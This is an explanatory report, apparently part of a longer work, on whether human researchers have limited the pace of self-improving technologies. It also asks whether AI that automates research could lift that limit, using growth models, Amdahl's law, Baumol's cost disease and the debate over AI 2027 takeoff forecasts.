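# Human researchers as the bottleneck in self-accelerating technologies, and whether AI removes it

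## Technologies that help to improve themselves, and the claim that people set their pace

Many technologies are part of a feedback loop, in which people use the current version of a technology to make a better one. Engineers design new computer chips on computers that contain earlier chips, and machinists cut the parts of new machine tools on older machine tools. AI is a recent case. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

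In older technologies that helped to improve themselves, new generations of tools did not arrive faster and faster. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2010, a pattern known as Moore's law. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) describes this rate as stable over the whole period. The doublings came no closer together, even though a computer of 2010 was a far better design tool than a computer of 1971.

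One explanation is that the tools got faster but the people using them did not. On this view, human thinking, training and coordination formed a bottleneck. A bottleneck is a step or input so scarce that it sets the pace of the whole process, so speeding up anything else helps little. The explanation matters now because AI may come to do the researchers' own work. AI could remove the limit if it was people, but a large supply of artificial researchers would change much less if the limit lay elsewhere.

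### What a feedback loop does and does not imply

People often confuse three claims about these technologies: that a feedback loop exists, that it speeds up progress, and that it sustains its own acceleration.

It is easy to show that some technologies help to improve themselves. Computer chips, for example, helped engineers design later chips. According to the Computer History Museum's *1966*, a short account of early design software, IBM engineers were by that year entering circuit designs on graphical displays and using computers to check them for errors and convert them automatically into the patterns used in manufacture. This does not show how much later the next chips would have arrived without that help.

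Testing this would require changing the tools and leaving everything else the same. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed such a thought experiment. Suppose that engineers at the chip maker Intel had to work on computers from 1998, or that they received sealed computers from 2018 but none of the knowledge from that year. Yudkowsky took the doubling time of chips to be eighteen months and guessed that it would change to about nineteen months with the old computers or seventeen with the new ones. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would use clusters of old machines, at a cost that would still be small relative to its income. Neither had figures from Intel, so the proposed test is more useful than the estimates.

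A loop may also speed things up once and then stop. Yudkowsky's example is a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into machine instructions. A compiler that can make other programs faster can also make itself faster, but only once. Yudkowsky compares it to a person earning $100,000 a year who buys a bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. Their income rises by $500 and stays there. If the same person put $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvested four-fifths of the interest, the holding would grow by 4 per cent a year for as long as they kept reinvesting.

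Even that is compounding at a constant rate, which is not yet acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson made a related point in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, that each factor in a loop can encourage the next without growth accelerating. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the technology's own feedback raises the growth rate, with no growth in people, chips or other outside inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for AI, and it applies equally well to machine tools.

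### Research labour, the stock of ideas and three kinds of growth

Economists have a compact way of separating these cases. In several growth models of the early 1990s, the growth rate of knowledge was proportional to the number of researchers, so a growing research workforce should have brought ever faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial economies contradicted this prediction, and proposed a modified model. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, restates its central equation in a simple form:

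new ideas per year = δ × L × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of ideas they can draw on. For a single technology, A can stand for its level of performance. The constant δ reflects how productive researchers are to begin with. The exponent φ measures how strongly the existing stock affects the discovery of new ideas.

That exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If φ is 0.5, a stock of ideas one per cent larger gives about half a per cent more new ideas each year from the same researchers. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, explains φ as the net result of two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries make today's researchers more capable, but they also leave fewer easy discoveries to make. If the second effect is larger, φ is negative. A fuller version of the equation also puts an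 exponent on L, because twice as many researchers may partly duplicate one another's work and so find fewer than twice as many ideas.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the stock, which is δ × L ÷ A^(1 − φ). With a constant number of researchers, everything now depends on whether φ is below, at or above one. Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows at first by 10 per cent a year. The equation then gives these results:

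| φ | Growth rate when A has quadrupled | Time for first doubling | Time for second doubling | Time for third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 5% | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 10% | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 20% | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years |

When φ is zero, the existing stock of ideas gives researchers no net help, and they add the same amount every year. When φ is 0.5, they find twice as many new ideas a year once the stock has quadrupled. Each doubling of the stock comes sooner than it would without feedback, but the percentage growth rate still falls. When φ is one, growth is steady, like that of the reinvested bond. Growth accelerates by itself only when φ is above one. A technology can therefore improve itself usefully and still be far from runaway growth.

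If the case of 1.5 continued without limit, the stock of ideas would become infinite after twenty years, which no real technology could reach. Cunningham and colleagues stress that elasticities need not stay constant. A technology might pass the threshold for a while and then drop back below it, producing a spurt of growth.

Steady exponential progress is also possible when φ is below one, so it does not show that φ equals one. If φ is below one and the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n, the stock of ideas settles into growth at n ÷ (1 − φ). With φ at 0.5 and a research workforce that grows by 2 per cent a year, ideas grow by 4 per cent a year indefinitely. Jones notes that exponential growth in this model cannot last without population growth, because the population ultimately supplies the researchers. Someone who saw only the steady growth might credit the feedback loop for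 progress that depended on hiring more researchers. The research effort behind Moore's law did rise greatly over the decades.

### Complements and substitutes

In Jones's equation, better technology makes each researcher more or less productive but does not increase the number of researchers. Whether the equation describes research fairly depends on how the tools relate to the people.

A complement is an input that makes another more useful but cannot replace it. A substitute can do the same work as another input and so replace it. Translation software is a substitute when it replaces human translators at a public event, an example from *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). A microscope is a complement to a biologist because it produces no results without someone to use it.

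Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, and economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input replaces another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, follow the usual convention of calling inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above one and complements when it is below one. At zero, neither input can replace the other.

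The difference is very large when one input improves much faster than the other. Suppose a project depends equally on computing and human thought, and computing increases a thousandfold while human thought stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, the standard formula gives about 266 times the output. If it is 0.5, output does not quite double, and more computing can never push it past double because human thought has become the limit.

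The same tool can replace some human work and complement other work. The Computer History Museum's *How Many Engineers Does it Take to Design an IC?* describes how, in the early days of integrated circuits, one or two engineers with slide rules or calculators could design a circuit, and a layout person then drew the masks on plastic sheets. Software now generates the layouts, but teams of engineers still design the circuits by writing them out in high-level languages, and the software complements their work. The pace of the technology as a whole depends less on how many human tasks a tool takes over than on whether any necessary ones remain and how long those take.

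### The human-bottleneck claim and its rivals

In its strongest form, the claim is that research always included work only people could do. Someone had to choose the problem, judge whether a result was real, decide what to try next, and teach newcomers to do the same. Tools from the slide rule to the circuit simulator made researchers more productive and took over some of their chores, but some necessary work always remained for people. They thought no faster than before, and new researchers still took years to train. Better tools therefore shortened the parts of the job that were already getting faster, and the human part took up a growing share of the remaining time. The pace came to depend on how many capable people a field had and how well they could work together. AI fit this pattern until recently. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, humans drove every step of AI development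 for most of its history.

If the claim is right, a technology that could replace researchers would differ in kind from one that equips them. L would then rise along with A, and the loop would gain a path that earlier technologies lacked. Jones allows that growth could speed up if machines replaced people in producing ideas, and Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that AI may differ from earlier loops in how far it substitutes for humans across research tasks. Whether this would be enough for the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 depends on further conditions, including diminishing returns.

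Yudkowsky illustrates the difference by imagining chip engineers who are themselves software and run on the chips they design. If each doubling takes eighteen months of their own working time, the first takes eighteen months on the calendar, the second nine and the third four and a half, so all later doublings would fall within three years of the start. Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast. The example also assumes that the customers and investors run on the same chips, and that robots with fast sensors and manipulators do the physical work. If only the engineers sped up, they might spend most of their time waiting for a factory.

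Something other than the supply of human researchers may have set the pace. It may have been capital, since laboratories and factories cost money and a field can move no faster than someone is willing to pay for them. It may have been materials and construction, since, as Chan and colleagues point out, improvements in computer hardware typically depend on manufacturing and building cycles that take years. Demand may also have set the pace, because firms have little reason to improve a product faster than customers will pay for the improvements. Or the problems may have become harder, so that each further percentage gain needed more research effort than the last, whoever supplied it. In Jones's equation, this is the case where φ is below one.

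Harder problems and a shortage of researchers may slow a field at the same time. Harder problems require more research for a given gain, and the supply of researchers can limit how much research gets done. If both apply, adding researchers would help for a time but would not make the loop self-sustaining.

All five explanations predict that the old loops would not run away, so the fact that they did not is no evidence for any one of them over the others. A bottleneck is identified by the effect of adding more of an input, so imagining fewer or slower researchers does not settle much either. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. That is plausible, but progress would presumably also slow dramatically with a tenth of the chips, and the same is true of any necessary input.

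Evidence for the claim would therefore include fields that hardly sped up when they acquired much better tools, but did speed up when they acquired more able researchers with the same equipment and funds. Stronger evidence would be a field where machines took over nearly all of the human work and progress then quickened in proportion. Evidence against the claim would include trained people waiting for equipment, materials or money, or a field where machines did the researchers' work and the pace stayed the same.

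If a field doubles its staff and progress barely changes, the reason is hard to identify. The problems may have become harder, or the new researchers may have duplicated one another's work or still been learning the subject. The last two are also human limits, but hiring cannot remove them. Industry-wide figures seldom separate these explanations, because firms tend to hire researchers and buy equipment in the same good years. Episodes in which one input changed and the others stayed roughly constant are better evidence.

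## How much research speeds up when only part of it is automated

Most research tools automate some steps and leave the rest to people. A field may therefore speed up very little after adopting one, because the remaining steps still take as long as before. The speedup depends on how much of the work the tool covers and on whether more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

### Amdahl's law

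Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. A tool that makes coding ten times faster cuts the 40 days to 4, so the project takes 64 days and runs 1.56 times as fast. If coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days and run 1.67 times as fast. After the tenfold improvement, faster coding can therefore save at most 4 more days.

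Amdahl's law is the general form of this calculation. Let s be the share of the original time that goes on work the tool does not speed up, and let the rest become k times faster. The project then takes s + (1 − s) ÷ k of its original time, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

As k grows, the term (1 − s) ÷ k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ s. In the example s is 0.6, so the cap is 1.67. The cap is 10 if a tenth of the work stays slow, and 100 if a hundredth does.

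The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers with many processors working in parallel. About 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs were for "data management housekeeping", a share that had hardly changed in ten years. These instructions seemed to need to run in sequence, so extra processors could not share them. Amdahl thought that a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. On that estimate, a parallel computer could run at most five to seven times as fast as a sequential one, however many processors it had. The paper contains no equations, and its argument was only later put into a formula.

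Amdahl did not regard the slow part as permanent. He was arguing for faster single processors, and he pointed out that designers had overcome one obstacle after another. The cap on overall speedup applies when only one part of a job gets faster and the job itself stays the same.

### When faster tools lead to larger jobs

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States challenged the assumption that the size of a job is fixed. He reported results from a 1,024-processor computer running three physical simulations: stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. The sequential share of these programs was between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. For a job of fixed size, Amdahl's formula would then allow a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson's team measured speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

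The team got these results by enlarging the problems to suit the machine. Gustafson argued that people with a more powerful computer seldom use it to run the old problem faster. They divide space into a finer grid or add time steps until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. Loading the program takes the same time however fine the grid is, but the work that processors can share grows with the number of processors. If s′ is the sequential share of the time on the new machine, a single processor would need s′ + (1 − s′) × N times as long as N processors to do the same work. This ratio grows without limit as N increases.

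The speed-up for the 100-day project is much larger on this measure. Suppose the team keeps its old schedule and still codes for 40 days, but produces ten times as much code with the faster tool. The same output would have taken 60 + 400 = 460 days with the old methods, so the speed-up is 4.6. But this counts every additional line of code as being worth as much as the original ones, and the team may not learn 4.6 times as much.

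Gustafson's reply to Amdahl applies to research in which the slow work stays the same as the problem grows. A group that has designed a climate simulation can run it on a finer grid without redesigning it, and a chemist with one test and one rule for picking out promising compounds can apply both to a much longer list. The reply does not help when the question is fixed, such as whether a particular bridge design is safe. More computing may settle that question sooner, but there is no larger problem to take on. The reply also does not help when the slow work grows with the fast work. If someone has to interpret every additional simulation, ten times as many simulations need ten times as much interpretation, and Amdahl's limit on the speedup applies again. The sequential work in Gustafson's programs did not grow with the problem, so they are a poor guide to research where human judgement is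 the slow part.

### A model with people, machines and a budget

Much research lies between these cases, because doing more of the fast work helps, but not as much as doing more of everything. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a model that covers the range. (He is not Charles Jones, the economist whose equation for the growth of ideas appeared earlier.) In the model, research consists of many tasks, and a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. People can do every task, and the laboratory uses a machine only for tasks that the machine does more cheaply.

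The results depend on the share of tasks that machines do, which Jones calls γ, on how productive the machines are at those tasks, and on the strength of the bottlenecks, θ. The value of θ determines which kind of average combines the outputs of separate tasks into progress. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and one of them rises to 1,000. If θ is 1, progress is the ordinary average and rises to about 500. If θ is 0, it is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two outputs, and rises to about 32. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller number, so progress does not quite double. This matches the earlier case of computing and human thought with an elasticity of substitution of one half. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the elasticity falls to zero and progress does not rise at all. Jones considers only negative values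 of θ, where there are real bottlenecks.

In the model, a small improvement in machines' productivity speeds up progress by the size of the improvement multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. If machines become 1 per cent more productive, the laboratory can get the same machine output for about 1 per cent less money. If machines take a third of the budget, this frees about a third of one per cent of it to spread over all the tasks, and progress speeds up by the same percentage because it is proportional to the budget. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones often uses one-third for machines. This overstates the machines' share, since buildings and materials account for much of the non-labour spending.

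As machines improve, each further improvement adds less to progress because the machines' share of spending falls. Suppose machines do half of the tasks and θ is −1. When machines produce four times as much per dollar as people, they take a third of the budget. At a hundred times they take about 9 per cent, and at ten thousand times about 1 per cent. The laboratory gains little from machine output that the human tasks cannot keep up with, so it moves the money to people. At ten thousand times, a further 1 per cent improvement in the machines raises progress by only about 0.01 per cent.

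### The limit with unlimited machine productivity

Jones's central result, equation 8 in the paper, also gives the most that machines could ever contribute. Write m for the cost of a unit of output on a machine task and h for the cost on a human task. Then

rate of progress = constant × budget ÷ [γ × m^b + (1 − γ) × h^b]^(1/b), where b = θ ÷ (θ − 1)

For any negative θ, b is positive. If machines improve without limit, m falls to zero and the whole machine term disappears, leaving budget ÷ [(1 − γ)^(1/b) × h]. If people did everything, γ would be zero and the same expression would be budget ÷ h. Dividing the first by the second, and using the fact that 1 ÷ b equals 1 − 1/θ, gives

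greatest speed-up = (1 − γ)^−(1 − 1/θ)

The greatest speed-up is therefore the human share of tasks raised to the power −(1 − 1/θ). If bottlenecks are completely rigid, 1/θ is zero and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is Amdahl's cap. Automating half of the tasks then makes research at most 2 times faster, and automating 90 per cent makes it at most 10 times faster. If θ is −1, the exponent is −2 and these limits rise to 4 times and 100 times.

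Suppose 100 researchers each work on one of 100 equally important tasks, and machines then take over 50 of the tasks at no cost. The 50 freed researchers join the others, so each remaining task has two people and its output doubles. If bottlenecks are rigid, progress only doubles, because machine output beyond what matches the human output is useless. If θ is −1, abundant machine output partly makes up for the scarce human output. This additional gain doubles progress again, making it four times as fast. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, ten people work on each remaining task and abundant machine output multiplies progress by another ten, making it 100 times as fast.

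Jones associates Amdahl's law with θ = −1, because the speed of a computer system is a harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. This holds if every task keeps the resources it started with. In Equation 8, the laboratory can also move money between tasks, and Amdahl's cap then corresponds to the rigid case, in which one task cannot substitute for another. In practice, a laboratory has limited ability to move people, since a programmer whose work has been automated may not be able to run a clinical trial.

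Measured from today, the remaining gains are smaller, because existing machines have already supplied part of them. Jones starts with machines at a third of spending and θ at −1. Unlimited improvement in everything machines already do would then make progress 2.25 times faster. If AI did only half of the non-labour tasks, with the rest left to things such as telescopes and buildings, the figure would be 1.44. Automating more human work has a much larger effect. If unlimited AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people still do, the limit would rise to 4, and at 90 per cent it would be 225. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over about half of those human tasks. New tools can also create new tasks for people, and when they do, the automated share rises more slowly than a list of the tools' abilities would suggest.

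These are multiples of the pace immediately after the change. Diminishing returns to research can then bring the percentage rate down again.

The strength of real bottlenecks is hard to measure. Jones relies mainly on a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimates were below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. However, the study compared teams of people, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to invert matrices that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced by anything like the same factor. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even with θ at 0, where there is no ceiling, a millionfold improvement in a task that made up 5 per cent of research would only double the pace.

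One recent case counts against completely rigid bottlenecks. Kwa (2026), writing at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses a formula with the same limit as Jones's to interpret a reported eightfold rise in code output per person at the AI company Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and bottlenecks were rigid, they would have had reason to produce at most twice as much code. For θ to be below −1, coding would have to be more than 23 times faster per hour and take up less than 17 per cent of their time, which Kwa finds implausible. The inference depends on the count of lines of code, which Anthropic itself says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Even if bottlenecks were rigid, people with a fast tool may write long-winded code or code of little use.

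### The dispute over AI forecasts

Differences in θ matter most for very large speed-ups, such as those in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the scenario's supporting documents, estimates how much faster AI software would improve as AI systems took over more of the research. The multiplier is 5 for a system that can do the coding of the best human engineer, faster and cheaply, and 25 for one that can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher. It is 250 for a system vastly better than any human researcher and 2,000 for one vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

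Steve Newman, a software engineer, objected to the AI 2027 scenario's timeline in a forum essay, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). The forecasters estimated that people working without AI would need well over a century to get through the scenario's stages, but the scenario fits them into a few years. Newman argued that such a speed-up is possible only if almost every activity in AI research accelerates, including collecting data, managing training runs and judging outputs that have no clear right answer. In the later discussion, Newman imagined AI research as 200 activities, ten of which AI hardly helps with. If those ten make up 1 per cent of the work, progress can be at most 100 times faster.

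Jones's limit shows how much automation the forecast requires. The table gives the largest share of the work that could stay at human speed without ruling out the forecast, if machines did everything else instantly.

| Speed-up in the forecast | Rigid bottlenecks | θ at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 45% |
| 25 | 4% | 20% |
| 250 | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 2.2% |

Research can speed up fivefold while humans still do a good deal of the work, especially in the softer case. A 2,000-fold speed-up is possible in either case only if humans do almost none of it, so Newman was right that the later stages require nearly complete automation.

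Kokotajlo and Lifland considered this problem in their forecast. They assume that the first of these systems makes coding about 100 times faster but estimate that it speeds up research only fivefold. They name waiting for experiments, discussing results and deciding what to do next as the new bottlenecks, and then estimate how far the faster coding could ease them. A company could switch all its computing power to its most urgent project for a time (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they spoiled a run (1.2 to 2) and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). They multiply these gains, deduct for blind spots that identical AI copies would share, and get 5.8, which they lower to 5.

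Kokotajlo and Lifland call the result a guess, and their method calls for caution. When they multiplied factors in the same way for a full AI researcher, they got a speed-up of 417. They judged this too high and settled on 25 with the help of small surveys of AI researchers. Multiplying the factors assumes that no gain reduces the others, which is doubtful when several of them save the same computing power.

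Earlier forecasters also allowed for partial automation. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two older models, one by Tom Davidson and one by the research organisation Epoch AI, that divide AI research into many tasks and track the percentage AI can do.

The forecasters' more general reply is that research is not a fixed series of tasks. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up at all. Amdahl's law seems to limit the overall speedup to a factor of two, but that limit assumes a fixed amount of work. If AI chooses much better experiments, researchers need fewer of them to learn the same amount, and progress can more than double. Newman accepted that this could happen with experiments but doubted that it extended to the many other activities involved in research. Newman also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments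 later than it became good at carrying them out.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a different reply in the comments. He argued that a system that does the whole job of the best human researcher by definition leaves no human task to act as the bottleneck. Even on Newman's ten activities, an AI that was only as good as a person but worked thirty times faster would finish thirty times sooner. Newman agreed in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, that the objection no longer applies to a stage once AI has reached it. Newman still had doubts about how long it would take to build systems with such broad abilities, and whether limited computing power and data would allow the speed-ups.

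Greenblatt agreed that computing power could be an important limit. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff working four times faster would make AI progress only about 1.75 times faster, because the computing power for experiments and training would not increase as well. Amdahl's arithmetic holds whichever side is right, but after full automation the slow part would no longer be the human researchers.

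### Novel decisions as the slow part

Until AI can do the whole job, the cap on the speed-up depends on which parts of research stay with people. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) proposes that these are the novel decisions, meaning those where an AI system cannot reliably infer from its existing knowledge what the person in charge would want. If ν is the share of such decisions, it replaces s in Amdahl's law, and the speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ ν.

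In Liang's model, a person has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the project into pieces that AI can handle. The effort each task takes grows in proportion to the size of the project. A better AI system reduces the human effort per decision, but a project twice as large still needs twice the effort. Liang simulated projects of up to 5,000 decisions. With 30 per cent of decisions novel, a much more capable AI system reduced human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units. Effort stayed proportional to project size in every version, but this was built into the simulations, which Liang presents as illustrations rather than proof.

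Liang uses the model to interpret a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90 per cent of scientific labour is routine and the other 10 per cent is a chain of insights, each depending on the one before, the speed-up is capped at about tenfold, so a century of progress would take about a decade at best. But the 10 per cent is an assumption. The cap also depends on the bottlenecks being rigid, because with θ at −1 the same 10 per cent would allow a hundredfold speed-up. Liang accepts Gustafson's reply for routine work, since people can use AI to take on many more problems of a familiar kind in the same time.

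Several of the assumptions Liang states could fail. One high-level instruction may settle many later decisions. Automatic tests and proof checkers can replace human inspection, and Liang acknowledges that this might let AI explore mathematics without human guidance. An AI system that learned during a project might also need fewer instructions as it went on. If the share of novel decisions fell in inverse proportion to the number of decisions already made, human effort would grow only with the logarithm of the project's size. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail. The model also assumes that people must make every novel decision. If AI systems could make these decisions well, a high share of them would no longer imply much human work.

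A faster AI system would shorten a chain of insights in which each depends on the last, but more copies of the same system would not. Liang notes that an AI system thinking 100 times as fast as a human researcher could get through a year of such insights in a few days. Amdahl made the same distinction about computers in 1967, when speeding up sequential work took a faster processor rather than more processors. Human researchers have been hard to speed up, so fields have mostly added more of them.

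## How slow tasks come to dominate cost: the Baumol effect and weak links

Adding people becomes more expensive over time if their work does not speed up. As machines make other workers more productive, wages rise across the economy, and employers have to match them even for work that takes as long as ever. The cost of work whose productivity grows slowly therefore rises relative to that of other work. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who used it to explain why cities, colleges and theatres kept needing more money. Economists now use the same reasoning to estimate how much AI could raise growth.

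### Baumol's argument

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided economic activities into two groups. In the first, which includes manufacturing, innovation and investment keep raising output per hour of work. People who buy an air conditioner do not care how much labour went into it, so the maker can use less without spoiling the product. In the second, which includes teaching and live music, the labour is itself what people pay for. A half-hour performance by a horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and critics and audiences would not welcome a performance that used less.

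If productivity and wages in manufacturing both rise by 2 per cent a year, an hour of labour costs the manufacturer 2 per cent more but yields 2 per cent more goods, so each item costs the same as before. Musicians' wages have to rise roughly in step, or musicians would eventually leave for other jobs. But an hour of their labour yields no more music than before, so a concert costs 2 per cent more every year. This happens even if the orchestra is well managed, because the cause is productivity growth in other industries.

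If customers can do without the slow activity, they buy less of it and it may nearly disappear, as happened to large, stately private houses. If they keep buying it in the same proportion to manufactured goods, more and more workers have to move into it. In Baumol's model, overall growth then equals the growth rate of manufacturing productivity multiplied by the share of workers still in manufacturing. With a constant workforce, overall growth falls towards zero as that share shrinks, even though manufacturing productivity keeps growing at the same rate.

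The same thing can happen inside a research project. Suppose every result needs one simulation and one interpretation, and each accounts for half the cost at first. Simulation becomes 10 per cent more productive every year, while interpretation does not improve.

| Years | Interpretation's share of cost | Results per unit of cost | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 4.8% |
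| 10 | 72% | 1.44 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 92% | 1.83 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 99% | 1.98 | 0.1% |

After 25 years, simulations are almost eleven times as productive, and interpretation makes up about 92 per cent of the cost. The project's results per unit of cost can at most double, which is the same cap that Amdahl's law gives.

Unlike a horn quintet, where the players' labour is itself the product, research uses labour only to get a result. A patient who takes a new drug does not care how many hours of human thought went into it, just as the buyer of an air conditioner does not care how much factory labour it took. The human part of research has been slow because no machine could do it, so a machine that could would remove the cause of the slowness. Baumol described the division between these two kinds of activity as a matter of degree, and noted that mass media had created close substitutes for live performance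 at far higher productivity.

### Weak links and unlimited output

The Baumol effect requires only an elasticity of substitution below one, so it can occur even though few tasks in an economy have to be done in fixed proportions. If the price of one task falls by 1 per cent relative to another and the elasticity between them is 0.5, buyers use about 0.5 per cent more of that task relative to the other. The increase in use is smaller than the fall in price, so that task's share of spending falls.

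An elasticity below one also puts a ceiling on total output, as in the earlier example of computing and human thought. The standard formula shows why. Call the elasticity σ, and let F and S be the outputs of a fast-improving and a slow-improving task. Then

total output = [a × F^(−k) + (1 − a) × S^(−k)]^(−1/k), where k = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

The constant a sets the importance of the fast task. If σ is below one, k is positive, so F^(−k), which equals 1 ÷ F^k, shrinks to zero as F grows without limit. Total output then approaches S × (1 − a)^(−1/k), a finite limit set by the slow task. If σ is above one, k is negative, so F^(−k) grows without limit as F does, and so does total output.

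Economists call the slow task a weak link, a necessary task that limits output however well the other tasks are done. The idea owes much to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of 1993. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger partly inspired the theory, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A rubber seal called an O-ring became brittle in the cold and leaked, and the shuttle was lost despite the quality of its other parts.

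*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) rewrites the formula in terms of observable spending. It finds that if tasks that make up a share s of the economy became unlimited and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)). Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Charles Jones also gave the 2 per cent figure in a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026).

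This figure covers only the work that software already does. Software that could take over the work of accountants or researchers would affect a much larger share of the economy. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited automation of all cognitive labour, which they assume makes up a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, this raises output by just under a fifth.

That result is low partly because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the displaced workers produce nothing. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the resources already there, the gain would be about 78 per cent. The true figure would probably lie between the two, since workers cannot quickly retrain for very different jobs, such as from accountant to electrician.

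Part of the evidence for an elasticity below one comes from computers. Their share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 per cent, although computing power grew enormously. With an elasticity above one, the share should have kept rising. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of the elasticity between machines and labour in general, most of which lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower still.

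### Automating ideas as well as goods

In a paper first circulated in 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI. A later talk by Charles Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, separates the two roles they gave AI, helping to make goods and helping to make ideas. Both kinds of production consist of many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them.

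As in Benjamin Jones's model of research, automation helps partly by freeing people for the tasks that remain. If machines take over 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year and σ is 0.3, the effect is the same as increasing the workforce by 2 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.9 per cent a year, as long as output on the automated tasks keeps pace.

Steady automation of research can therefore replace the growth in the number of researchers that kept ideas growing in Charles Jones's earlier equation. With φ at 0.5, ideas could grow by about 5.7 per cent a year even if the number of researchers stayed constant. If automation stopped while people still had to do some research tasks, this source of growth would end, however good the machines became at the others. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

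### Nordhaus's search for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such an explosion was coming. He defined a singularity as the point at which economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. Whether growth explodes again depends mainly on an elasticity of substitution, here between information technology and everything else. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, in which capital became 10 per cent more productive every year, growth became explosive after about 70 years. With an elasticity below one, growth in output per person would eventually fall to zero.

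Nordhaus first looked at American consumer spending since 1929, divided into 89 categories. The goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending, as Baumol would have expected, but this slowed growth by only about 0.1 per cent a year. He then applied six tests to production.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous: close to one |
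| Productivity growth speeds up | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, but it would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Yes, but the turning point is over a century away |
| Official figures miss fast growth outside information technology | No |

These results are good evidence that computers had not set off accelerating growth by about 2015, but weaker evidence about the future, because the dates come from extending slow trends and the last human tasks may matter far more than the earlier ones. In Nordhaus's example of an aircraft, labour productivity doubles when the number of pilots falls from two to one, and becomes infinite when it falls from one to zero. A trend measured while every aircraft still had a pilot would be little help in predicting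 that final jump.

### How much past growth came from automation

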